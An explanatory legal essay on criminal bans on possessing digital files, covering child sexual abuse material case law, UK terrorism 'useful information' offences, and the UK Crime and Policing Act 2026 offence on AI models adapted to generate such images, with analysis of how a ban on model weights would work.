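# Criminal bans on possessing digital files: how they are enforced, and what a ban on AI model weights would require

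## What possession offences for digital files are and how they are enforced

A person commits a possession offence by having control of a prohibited thing, with the required knowledge, whether or not they use it or pass it on. Familiar examples are drugs, firearms and stolen goods. Legislators have also applied the idea to films and photographs, and later to computer files. Files differ from drugs because anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, and the owner may keep one copy on a phone and another on a server abroad.

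Three kinds of digital file show how such bans work:

- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Legislators prohibit it for what it records.
- Documents useful to terrorists, such as instructions for making a bomb. The ground for the ban is the help they could give to someone preparing an attack.
- AI models that someone has made or adapted to generate CSAM. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains the offence, as an article on the legal publishing site Mondaq reports, and it turns on that purpose.

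In June 2026 the European Union's Parliament and Council also provisionally agreed to make it a crime to acquire or possess an AI system designed or adapted specifically to produce CSAM. The offence would carry up to two years in prison.

### Having a file, as distinct from making, supplying or using it

One American prosecution charged these acts separately. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), as published by LAW.co, the government alleged that a software engineer in Wisconsin used an AI image generator to create obscene pictures of children who do not exist, and sent some of them to a real minor. Prosecutors charged him with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to someone under sixteen, and possessing them. For the possession charge, they had to prove only that he knowingly had at least one such image, that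 it was obscene, and that it had some connection with interstate commerce. The trial judge dismissed that charge and let the others proceed, and on 25 August 2026 the appeals court agreed with him.

Police who find a file on a laptop often cannot tell who made it, and they may have no buyer or recipient to call as a witness. A possession charge avoids both problems, which makes it useful to prosecutors. Some legislatures take a middle course and punish possession with a view to distribution, which requires evidence of a plan to distribute the file.

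Despite this convenience, possession offences are difficult to enforce, mostly because they apply even to someone who has dealt with nobody, and the evidence is inside a home or on a personal device. Authorities can enforce a ban on supply largely where suppliers advertise and deal, because strangers can see them there.

### Why legislators punish the holder

The oldest argument for banning CSAM is that each copy harms the person shown. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), when it upheld a ban on distribution after a man sold two films to an undercover police officer. The Court reasoned that the films are a permanent record of what happened to the child, and that circulating them makes the injury worse because the victim grows up knowing that strangers are watching. If so, people who keep copies prolong the harm, and could reduce it by destroying them.

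A second argument is that punishing possession reduces demand. *Ferber* describes the production of CSAM as a hidden industry that nonetheless needs a visible network of sellers, so the practical way to stop the abuse is to "dry up the market". The case used this argument to justify punishing sellers, and legislators soon extended it to their customers. The Alaska Legislature's *Sponsor Statement Senate Bill 252* pointed out that the state already banned production and distribution, and said that a possession offence would "close the loop". The argument is plausible, but the judges who accepted it asked only whether a legislature could reasonably believe it, and did not require figures showing that production falls when possession becomes a crime. It is also somewhat weaker where people swap old copies for free, because it assumes a trade.

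Neither argument gives much support to a ban on bomb manuals, because no child is harmed in making them and their continued existence does not victimise anyone. The case for banning them is that having the file is a step towards violence, and that police should be able to act before the holder goes further. The strength of this case depends on how many holders would go on to do harm and how much the file would help them, and legislators seldom know either with any precision. Where the possible harm is mass killing, early intervention may be justified even if only a small proportion of holders would go on to attempt it. Applied loosely, the same reasoning would also cover a great deal of ordinary technical reading.

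### What the U.S. Constitution permits

American judges have had to test each of these arguments because the First Amendment protects speech, and a ban on recorded material must be justified under it.

The history of possession offences for digital files begins with a ban on possessing obscene material, which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Officers with a warrant to look for evidence of illegal bookmaking had found three reels of film in a desk drawer in Robert Stanley's bedroom. They played the films on his projector, judged them obscene and arrested him for possession, a felony that carried one to five years. The Court accepted that Georgia could regulate the sale of obscene material, but held that it could not punish a man for keeping it at home. Justice Marshall wrote that a state "has no business" deciding what people read or watch in their own homes.

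Georgia had offered three justifications. The first was protecting the viewer's mind, which the Court rejected as control of private thoughts. The second was that obscene material leads to sexual violence. The Court found little evidence for this and added that a state could no more ban possession on that ground than it could ban chemistry books because readers might use them to distil illegal spirits. The third was that intent to distribute is hard to prove, so Georgia needed the possession offence. The Court doubted this and held that, even if it were true, easier enforcement could not outweigh the right.

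Three justices in *Stanley* would have reversed the conviction because of the search alone, since the warrant covered gambling records and the officers had spent some fifty minutes watching films to find out what they were. The majority said in a footnote that its decision did not affect the power to ban possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. It also declined to express a view on other kinds of recorded material, such as documents that could injure national defence, where "compelling reasons" might override the individual's right.

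CSAM turned out to be such a case. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man sentenced in Ohio to six months in prison for four photographs that police found in his home. Justice White, who had voted for Stanley, wrote for a majority of six against Osborne. He reasoned that Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer from himself, whereas Ohio was protecting the children in the pictures. He relied on both of the *Ferber* arguments. Ohio said that sellers had gone underground since 1982, so pursuing them was no longer enough, and nineteen states had by then made possession a crime. A ban would also encourage holders to destroy their copies. White added that offenders use such images to persuade other children to take part in abuse.

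The U.S. Supreme Court limited that exception twelve years later, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including images made entirely by computer, and the Court struck the extension down. It said that *Ferber* rested on how the material was made, and that a wholly virtual image records no crime and has no victim in its production. It called any link between the image and later abuse "contingent and indirect". The government argued that virtual images feed the market for real ones, but the Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if computer images would do. The Court also said the government could not ban lawful images merely because investigators struggle to tell them from unlawful ones.

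Image generators have raised doubts about that last answer. In *Anderegg* the appeals court acknowledged that AI-generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, and expressed some concern about where the precedents draw the line. It still considered itself bound by them and held that Anderegg could not be prosecuted for possessing obscene images of non-existent children in his own home. Two of the three judges suggested in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court look at the question again, according to a summary by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. The protection is narrow, however. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene drawn images argued that the drawings showed no real child. Another federal appeals court answered that obscenity has no First Amendment protection whether or not a real child is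 shown. Together, the two rulings suggest that Americans may keep some images at home even though receiving them is a crime.

In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distribution. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession alone a crime. Both offences cover "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Possessing a realistic indecent AI image of a child who never existed is therefore a crime there, though keeping the same image at home may be lawful in Wisconsin.

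### The chain that every ban depends on

A statute by itself finds nobody. Between the text and any effect on the world lie eight tasks, and the state has to manage all of them:

1. Define. The legislature states in words which files it prohibits.
2. Identify. Someone with the authority to do so looks at a particular file and decides whether it fits those words.
3. Detect. A company or police force finds other copies, often by comparing short codes computed from files with a list of codes for known ones.
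4. Report. Whoever finds a copy tells a body that can act on it.
5. Search. Police gain lawful access to the account, the device or the home.
6. Prove. Prosecutors show that the accused controlled the file and had the knowledge that the offence requires.
7. Exempt. The legislature protects people who must handle such files in their work, among them investigators and judges.
8. Measure. Officials count what enforcement has achieved, what it cost and how often it went wrong.

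A problem in one task tends to show up in another, as it did in *Osborne*. Ohio's statute, read literally, covered any picture of a naked minor who was not the holder's own child or ward. It avoided absurd results partly through a long exemption for doctors, teachers, librarians, clergy and others with a proper purpose. After the trial, the Ohio Supreme Court narrowed the definition to lewd exhibition or a graphic focus on the genitals, and added a mental element, recklessness, that the drafters had left out. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban but set aside the conviction and ordered a new trial, because the jury had not been told that it must find lewdness.

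In an ordinary case, a man uploads an image to a cloud-storage account. The company's software computes a code from the file and matches it to a code on a list of known CSAM. The code is on the list because a reviewer once examined the image and judged that it met the legal definition. The company sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports, and NCMEC passes it to police where the man seems to live. Detectives link the account to a name and address, use this evidence to get a warrant from a judge, and seize his laptop and phones. A forensic examiner finds the image again, along with others like it. The examiner also finds records of searches for such material, which make it hard for him to claim that the files arrived by accident. His lawyer argues that the first inspection of the account was unlawful, but the judge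 disagrees. No exemption applies, and the jury convicts him.

Real cases follow this outline with variations. The *Anderegg* investigation began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram account to NCMEC. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home under a warrant. In a separate trial that began in Springfield on 1 June 2026, data from the defendant's computer showed repeated web searches for CSAM, and the jury found him guilty in about fifty minutes (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The legality of the search is often the most contested point. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) describes a man serving ten years who argued that investigators had obtained his Dropbox files through an unreasonable search. He lost, but U.S. appeals courts disagree about whether a user consents to such a search by accepting a company's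 terms of service.

### Model weights and open-weight models

An AI model is stored as one or more files of numbers, called model weights. During training, the developer's computers process a very large quantity of text or images and adjust these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's output. A comparatively small program then uses the finished weights to calculate a response to whatever the user types, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

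Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Those customers do not possess the weights, so a ban on possessing them would not cover those customers, but the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Stable Diffusion, the image generator in *Anderegg*, is one example. According to the government, Anderegg installed it on his personal laptop and added components that enabled it to depict genitalia. When people run a model on their own computers in this way, its developer cannot close an account to stop them or recall the copies they have already made.

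The reasons for banning CSAM do not easily apply to the weights of a general-purpose model. Weights depict nobody, so their circulation does not prolong a victim's injury. Training a general model is not in itself a crime, so reducing demand would not prevent criminal production. A ban would have to rest on what holders might do with the model. American courts found that kind of reason too weak to justify a ban on possessing obscene films, but the *Stanley* footnote leaves it available for firearms. The outcome would depend largely on whether judges saw weights as more like a gun or a chemistry book.

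## Defining prohibited documents by their use: the UK terrorism offences

In *Stanley*, the U.S. Supreme Court used a ban on chemistry books as an example of something a state plainly could not do. The United Kingdom punishes people for having instructional documents if the instructions would help a terrorist. Parliament therefore needed a definition that covers bomb manuals but not chemistry books, and British judges have spent years working out how far it extends.

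### What section 58 covers

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 concerns information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Broadly, the Act defines terrorism as serious violence, or the threat of it, intended to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and to influence a government or intimidate the public. If the attacker uses firearms or explosives, prosecutors need not show an aim of influencing or intimidating anyone. Section 58 does not list banned titles, so police, prosecutors and eventually jurors must judge each document by what a reader could do with it.

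A person can commit the offence by collecting or recording such information, or by possessing a document or electronic record that contains it. The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 extended the offence to viewing the information over the internet, from 12 April 2019, and raised the maximum sentence from ten years in prison to fifteen. The Home Office described the aim as updating terrorism offences "for the digital age" in its *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Bill European Convention on Human Rights Memorandum* (2018). Someone who reads a bomb manual on a website and saves nothing now needs an excuse, so section 58 is wider than an ordinary possession offence.

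The defence is "reasonable excuse", and subsection (3A) lists some cases that always count as one. A holder has a reasonable excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document was likely to contain information of this kind, or if they had it for work as a journalist or for academic research. Defendants may also offer excuses that are not on the list.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, settled what each side must show in *R v G; R v J* (2009). A trial goes through these steps:

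1. The prosecution proves that the defendant had control of a document containing information of the prohibited kind.
2. It proves that the defendant knew they had the document.
3. It proves that they knew what kind of information was in it, though not every detail.
4. The defendant may then offer evidence of a reasonable excuse.
5. If that evidence is enough to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt.

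The wording of section 58 requires the defendant to "prove" an excuse, but under section 118 of the Act the defendant only has to produce some evidence of one. The prosecution never has to show that the defendant meant to help a terrorist.

### Section 57 and the holder's purpose

Purpose matters much more in section 57. A person commits that offence by possessing any article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that they have it for a purpose connected with terrorism. The article may be ordinary, because the suspicion comes from the circumstances. A defendant who raises evidence of an innocent purpose must be acquitted unless the prosecution disproves that purpose. The maximum sentence is also fifteen years.

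Prosecutors can use section 57 for documents too. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of Mason Reynolds, a neo-Nazi with a library of weapons material, whose "article" was a detailed plan for attacking a synagogue. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, reports on these laws every year as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation.

Section 57 therefore covers fewer people than section 58 but more kinds of items. It is less useful to police who find a manual on someone's laptop and know little else about them, and section 58 covers that situation. But section 58 also applies to holders who had no terrorist purpose, so the definition of the document and the defence of reasonable excuse have to separate the guilty from everyone else.

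### What the document itself must show

The Court of Appeal first examined the definition closely in *K v R* (2008), usually cited as *R v K*. Prosecutors had charged K with possessing an al-Qaeda training manual on a CD and two other texts, one about organising and training jihadist movements and the other arguing that Muslims must work for an Islamic state. K's lawyer said section 58 was too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited, and pointed out that the officers who interviewed K had seemed unsure whether such publications could lead to a charge.

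The judges asked the prosecutor what "useful" meant, and wrote that they regretted he seemed not to have considered the question before. He argued that almost anything could qualify if the holder's intentions were bad enough. On this view, a London street atlas would fall within section 58 if its owner planned to give it to a terrorist to help them find their way.

The court rejected this. It held that the document must be likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist, so the section does not cover a text that merely encourages terrorism, though distributing such a text can be a separate offence under the Terrorism Act 2006. The information must also be suspicious in itself, of a kind that "calls for an explanation". Prosecutors may use outside evidence to explain what a document is, for instance that apparent nonsense is a code, but not to show that someone intended to misuse an innocuous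 document. Possessing the street atlas is therefore not an offence under the section, whatever its owner is planning, and prosecutors must charge the plan under another law.

This rule makes the definition easier to apply, because an officer or lawyer can read the document and form a view without first investigating the holder. It also protects ordinary reference works. In *AY, R. v* (2010), the Court of Appeal described an objective test of whether the document is likely to be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person".

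Documents with both lawful and terrorist uses are harder to classify. In Judiciary NI's *The King v Fionnghuale Mary Theresa Dympha Marie Nuala Perry* (2024), the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal repeated that section 58 is directed at information that would typically be of use to terrorists, but need not be useful only to them. A textbook on explosives, for example, is useful to quarry engineers as well as bombers. Prosecutors relied on such textbooks, along with bomb plans and a diagram of a pipe bomb, in the case of a young prisoner whom the courts called G. For a book like this, the outcome is likely to depend on the defendant's excuse more than on the definition.

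### Which excuses fail

In *K* the Court of Appeal held that any purpose other than helping terrorism could be a "reasonable excuse", even a criminal one. The judges had asked the prosecutor whether a man who wanted bomb-making instructions so that he could rob a bank should be guilty under section 58, and he had no ready answer.

Prison staff searched G's cell repeatedly and found the bomb material, along with maps of a Territorial Army centre that marked the armoury. He said he had left the material to be found because he wanted to "wind up" officers who were provoking him. A psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and concluded that G had gathered the material as a direct result of his illness, probably after hearing voices he took to be officers whispering about him. The trial judge ruled that none of this could be a reasonable excuse. In *G v R* (2008), the Court of Appeal followed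 *K* and disagreed, since annoying the staff was not a terrorist purpose.

In 2009 the House of Lords overruled *K* and restored the trial judge's ruling. Lord Phillips, who had written the judgment in *K*, was one of the five judges. The judges said that the Court of Appeal had in effect read the defence in section 57 into section 58, which made the word "reasonable" redundant. On that reading, someone who had details of the Home Secretary's security system because he planned to burgle her house, or to murder her for personal reasons, would have had to be acquitted. The judges held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that neither G's wish to provoke the officers nor his illness could make his excuse reasonable.

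This is the more natural reading of the words, but it means that people with no connection to terrorism can be guilty under a terrorism statute. A mentally ill prisoner who wanted attention is an uncomfortable example.

The Lords declined to list the excuses that would succeed. They held that a judge must leave an excuse to the jury unless no reasonable jury could accept it, and may suggest factors for the jury to consider, such as the defendant's age, background and associates, and how long they kept the material.

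The prosecution tried to narrow the reasonable excuse defence in *AY*. The defendant had manuals on explosives and a video on making a suicide vest, and said he had downloaded them to help Somalis resist an Ethiopian invasion. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. Before the retrial, prosecutors argued that a defendant's purpose is irrelevant under section 58, or at least that planning to use the information in combat could never be an excuse. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments, noting that nearly every excuse states a purpose, whether the person is a student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare or a bomb-disposal expert preparing to train soldiers.

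The prosecution could still win by showing that the explanation was false or by persuading the jury that it was not good enough even if true. The judges accepted that a more dangerous document would usually need a better excuse.

AY could put his argument to a jury because he claimed a purely defensive purpose. Three years earlier, in *R v F* (2007), the court had rejected a broader political excuse. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, a defendant could not excuse documents on the ground that they came from an effort to change an illegal or undemocratic regime.

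### Whether people can know what is illegal

J, the other defendant in the 2009 case, was a Gambian man named Pa Monde Jobe. Police arrested him in Birmingham in December 2006 with a large collection of extremist files, including military and al-Qaeda training manuals. He said he had been researching military training because he was thinking of joining the Gambian army, and that he had not known everything that was on a CD he had acquired.

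The uncertainty led him to change his plea twice. He pleaded guilty in February 2008 after the judge indicated a maximum of four years. Twelve days later the Court of Appeal decided *K*, which seemed to give him a defence, and he withdrew the plea. The House of Lords then overruled *K*. He pleaded guilty again, was sentenced to three years and nine months, and left prison almost immediately because of the time he had already spent in custody.

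Jobe complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance what a reasonable excuse was, since juries give no reasons and different juries may disagree. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the court unanimously rejected his application as manifestly ill-founded. It held that a new offence always carries some uncertainty until courts interpret it, that "reasonable excuse" was already familiar from other English statutes, and that the Lords had explained clearly how a trial would proceed. It distinguished not knowing what may count as an excuse from not knowing whether a jury will accept a particular one. It also rejected his freedom of expression complaint, partly because section 58 punishes only people who lack a reasonable excuse.

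The distinction is sound as law but offers limited help to someone deciding whether to keep a file. Jobe had also objected to relying on prosecutors' restraint to limit a wide offence. The House of Lords had pointed to one such safeguard, the requirement that the Director of Public Prosecutions consent to section 58 prosecutions. It took this requirement as an acknowledgement that not every breach should be prosecuted.

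### A student, a journalist and a collector

If three people have the same bomb-making manual on their laptops and each knows what it is, the prosecution can prove its case against all of them in the same way. Their cases differ only in each person's excuse for having it.

The student is writing a thesis on insurgency. Before subsection (3A), a jury would have had to decide whether this was a reasonable excuse. Academic research now counts as one automatically, so the only question is whether the student really had the manual for that purpose. A supervisor's emails or a draft chapter would probably be enough to show this. A student who downloaded the manual out of interest, unconnected to any academic work, would have a much weaker defence.

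Journalists have similar protection. The Act refers to "carrying out work as a journalist" and does not require employment or a press card, so a freelance should qualify. Someone who posts occasionally about extremism would find it harder to show that this was work. For both research and journalism, the excuse depends on why the person has the document, so it may weaken if they keep it for years after finishing the thesis or article.

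The collector has no plan or project, but likes forbidden things or is curious about how bombs work. Section 57 would probably not apply unless something in the circumstances pointed to terrorism. Section 58 does apply, and curiosity is not among the reasonable excuses listed in subsection (3A). A judge might let a jury consider it as an excuse, but the jurors could reject it even if they believed the collector.

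Morgan McKenzie, from Cwmbran in Wales, was convicted of possession although prosecutors found no evidence of a terrorist purpose. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen sentenced after guilty plea for possessing terrorist material*, he had discussed attacking an Oasis concert when he was 17 and had tried to buy knives. Prosecutors concluded that he was fantasising and seeking attention, and found no credible plot, so they charged him only with possession. He pleaded guilty and received 14 months in youth custody. His conduct went beyond collecting documents, but the offence he admitted would have been the same if he had never discussed an attack.

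A Manchester jury convicted Oliver Bel, 25, of possessing *The Anarchist's Cookbook*, and the judge sentenced him to two years in custody, according to Crimeline's summary of *Bel* (2021).

### How many people are prosecuted, and how many are children

Prosecutors in England and Wales brought terrorism-related charges against 86 people in 2024, equalling the 2017 record. Hall reports that the main charge for 29 of them was what he calls a documentary offence. Fourteen of these cases were about terrorist publications, seven were about encouraging terrorism, and eight were section 58 cases about manuals.

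Eight is a small number for a country of this size, but prosecutors use the section more often than that. The statistics count each person once, under their main charge, so they leave out some section 58 convictions. One is that of Axel Rudakubana, who had an al-Qaeda training manual but whose main charge was murder, for killing three children at a Southport dance class in July 2024.

Only two of the year's terrorism prosecutions ended in acquittal, and defendants pleaded guilty in about half of the cases. The conviction rate is weak evidence of whether jurors find people's excuses reasonable, since some defendants, like Jobe, plead guilty rather than put their excuse to a jury.

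Police in Great Britain arrested 39 children for terrorism offences of all kinds in 2024, 16 per cent of the 248 people arrested. They arrested 43 children out of 223 people in 2023, and 10 children in 2014. Hall understands from counter-terrorism police that the most common profile is a child involved in extreme right-wing material online. He attributes a record 22 non-custodial sentences in the year to March 2024 to the number of children before the courts.

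In *Teenager who downloaded terrorist material is sentenced* (2026), the Crown Prosecution Service describes one of the most recent cases, that of a 17-year-old from Merseyside. On 6 August 2025 he called police and told them he was thinking about carrying out a terrorist attack. Officers found a bag of kitchen knives at the address. He later admitted four section 58 offences for handbooks and other documents he had downloaded. On 5 March 2026 a judge at Liverpool Crown Court gave him a three-year Criminal Behaviour Order and a three-year Youth Rehabilitation Order with supervision, a curfew and a period of required residence.

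The prosecution accepted that he may have called partly to get help with his mental health. A possession charge let the court supervise him without proof that he had begun preparing an attack. It also gave a criminal record to a boy who had turned himself in, which may discourage others from reporting themselves.

### Early intervention and the punishment of curiosity

The argument for acting early is strongest when police have found the instructions but do not yet know what the holder intends. If they wait for evidence of a plot, the person may buy chemicals or choose a target before they find any, and some attackers go from reading to violence without telling anyone. The Crown Prosecution Service argued in McKenzie's case that his manuals posed a real risk to the public even though he had no actual plot.

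The Southport case is harder to interpret. Rudakubana's manual suggests that possession can be a warning sign, but prosecutors charged him with possessing it three months after the murders. The offence could have stopped him only if police had found the file beforehand.

The main objection is that section 58 also punishes people who would never have done more than collect the material, some of whom may have had reasons that have little to do with violence. Hall says that autism and poor mental health are "remarkably widespread amongst offenders", and that hoarding violent material may reflect an obsession with violence or, to some degree, autism. Dinesson (2022), in *(Un)reasonable excuses*, argues for reforming section 58, focusing on how courts have treated autistic defendants. An objective test is hard on these defendants because a jury may not accept an intense private interest as a reasonable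 excuse, even when it fully explains the download.

Hall does not call for abolishing the offence, and says he is impressed by the care with which police use their terrorism powers. But he wants alternatives for children, and wrote that these "cannot come soon enough", referring to Youth Diversion Orders, which the government had proposed in the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. He also sees a risk of "cognitive dissonance" when prosecutors use terrorism law against people who are not terrorists.

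Hall also warned more broadly about offences of this kind spreading. Early offences such as section 58 are unusual in criminal law, and legislators accepted them because of the threat of terrorism. When he wrote his report, a border security bill was adapting the offence of possessing material likely to be useful to a terrorist so that it could be used against organised immigration crime. He called the effects unpredictable and noted that no one in a role like his would review how the new offence worked.

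## Defining prohibited AI models: the UK offence on child sexual abuse image-generators

A police officer can read a bomb manual and judge whether it would help a terrorist, but nobody can judge model weights by reading them, because the weights of a model trained to produce CSAM look much like those of a model trained to produce landscapes. Parliament therefore defined the prohibited model by the purpose for which someone made or changed it.

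The definition is in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which adds sections 46A, 46B and 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main statute on sexual crime in England and Wales. The prohibited thing is called a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator" in the Act.

### How offenders adapt models, and how much material results

Offenders fine-tune ordinary image models, which means training them further, on large quantities of abuse images or on pictures of one particular child, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Fine-tuning may produce a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the original model. Adapters are cheap to make and require little technical skill. Some offenders sell their models at a large profit.

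Before this offence, UK law prohibited child sexual abuse images, but possessing a model made to generate them was not itself a crime. Police who found such a model on a laptop but no images could do little about it.

Most of the figures on the scale of the problem come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that assesses suspected CSAM and works to have it taken down. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024. All of the growth was in videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

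The fall did not last. The IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives the half-year figure as 6,310.

These counts depend partly on where analysts look and what people report to them. AI-generated images were only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the charity recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. More importantly for a ban on models, the figures count what the models produce, so they do not show how many models exist or how many people have one. A few widely shared models could account for most of the images.

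There is less evidence about the models themselves, but it is more disturbing. The government's factsheet describes an anonymous webpage, found by the IWF, with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. The IWF also found subscription sites that let customers generate images from a choice of models of children, some clearly based on known victims.

The argument in *Ferber* applies fairly directly to models like these. The file is built from a record of a real child's abuse, and each copy lets another person produce more images of that child. The argument is weaker for a model that depicts only invented children, although offenders may have trained it on real abuse images too.

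### What the Act prohibits

Under section 46A, a person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing so that someone can use it to create CSA images, or for "facilitating" their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, whether a person made the model or only possessed it.

"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence therefore covers a weights file, an adapter, an app and a website that generates images for its customers. The word "facilitating" extends the offence to items made to help produce images, even if they produce none themselves. A written guide might qualify as information in electronic form, although the Act covers guides separately by extending an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to include advice on creating CSA images.

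A "CSA image" can be an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, or a "prohibited image", a category from an earlier statute that covers drawings and cartoons. Sections 73 and 74 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 create corresponding offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish offence leaves out prohibited images. A model adapted to produce only cartoons of abuse would therefore be illegal to possess in England but would not be covered by the Scottish offence.

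The Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public without a good excuse, covers any article "made or adapted for use" in causing injury, such as a bayonet or a deliberately broken bottle. It also covers any other article that the carrier intends to use that way, such as a kitchen knife. Section 46A has an equivalent of the first rule but not the second. A man who downloads an ordinary image model because he wants to produce CSAM does not yet possess a CSA image-generator, just as the street atlas in *R v K* was not a terrorist document whatever its owner was planning. If he fine-tunes the model for that purpose, he has adapted it, and police can charge him before he has generated anything.

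The relevant purpose is that of whoever made or adapted the image-generator, so a collector who keeps an abuse model and never runs it is as guilty as one who uses it daily. The Act does not require this purpose to be the only or main one, so a seller could not escape liability by also advertising the model for legal pornography.

British nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

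### Who has a defence

Two defences are for people who came by a generator innocently:

- A person charged with possession can prove that someone sent them the generator without any request, and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering to supply one can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was.

Section 46B adds defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The section also protects the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service and GCHQ when they carry out their functions. It protects Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and anyone assisting it with its online safety work.

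In every case the accused has to "prove" the defence. The same word appears in section 58 of the Terrorism Act, but another section of that Act reduces the burden to producing some evidence. Sections 46A to 46C contain no such provision. A court might still read "prove" that way to protect the presumption of innocence, but a defendant could not count on it.

The offence has no general defence of having a legitimate reason, although Parliament included one in the Scottish offence of possessing a manual, in section 76 of the same Act. A criminologist who wanted to study these models would have to argue that the work helped to prevent crime.

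Internet services have immunities instead of defences. A company does not commit the offence if it merely carries data between users, or if it stores temporary copies to speed up transmission and removes them when it learns that the original has gone. A company that stores files for its users is protected if it did not know that a file was a generator, and promptly removed it or blocked access once it knew.

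### When the offence starts

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law when it received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 did not take effect that day. Under section 255, a government minister must set the start date by regulations. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide when their own versions begin.

The first regulations brought some parts of the Act into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an article for police forces by the law firm DWF. The official text of 25 August still marked section 72, on image-generators, as not in force. Other possession offences in the Act, on pornography that shows strangulation or sex between relatives, took effect on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ministers do not appear to have announced a date for section 72, and prosecutors cannot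 charge anyone under it until it starts.

Some press coverage has overstated the law's progress. The Free Press Journal reported in October that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model for this purpose, but the spokesperson it quoted said more cautiously that the government was "going further by banning" such models.

Once the offence starts, it will apply to files that people already have, because possession continues for as long as they keep them. Section 72 contains no grace period, though ministers may make transitional rules when they set the date. Announcing the date well in advance would give holders time to hide their copies, but it would also give them a reason to delete them, which was one of the benefits the U.S. Supreme Court expected from Ohio's ban in *Osborne*.

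### Applying the words to difficult cases

Holding a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion as its developer published it, should be lawful. Someone can misuse it to make CSAM, but its developer made it to produce images of all kinds, and on the ordinary meaning of the offence's wording, what a model can do is different from what someone made it for. The position is less certain if a developer tunes a model to produce sexual images of adults and knows that it depicts children just as readily. Foreseeing a use is not the same as making a model for that use, but a jury may infer that purpose if the developer foresaw the use and did nothing about it.

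The easiest case to judge is an adapter that an offender trained on the abuse images of one victim, and Parliament seems to have had this case in mind. The adapter has a single evident purpose, which is often stated in its name or sales listing. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a child is harder to judge, because one that a parent might make for birthday cards could be almost identical to one that an abuser might make to create CSAM. The prosecution would have to prove the purpose from messages, search history, or other files on the same computer.

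Merged models are harder to classify. People who share models often combine the weights of two or more into a new file, which others then merge again, and the result may contain no record of its origins. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a merged model made for drawing fantasy portraits, and one of its ancestors, several merges back, was a model that an offender had trained to produce CSAM. The Act does not settle whether the hobbyist's file is a CSAM image-generator. It is not one if the test is what the last person to change the file wanted, but it is if the offender's adaptation carries through to every descendant. The first reading seems more natural, because the "thing" on the hobbyist's computer is the merged file, and its maker wanted it for portraits.

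Even on the second reading, the hobbyist has a defence while he doesn't know about the ancestor and has no cause to suspect. He loses it if a news report or a warning on the download page tells him. The defence for unsolicited items, which allows a reasonable time to get rid of them, doesn't cover him because he asked for the file. A hosting company that learns the same fact is protected if it acts promptly, but he has no such protection. On a strict reading, he commits the offence from the moment he learns the truth until he deletes the file. No sensible prosecutor would charge him for an afternoon's delay, but he would be relying on prosecutors' restraint, which is what Jobe objected to in the terrorism cases.

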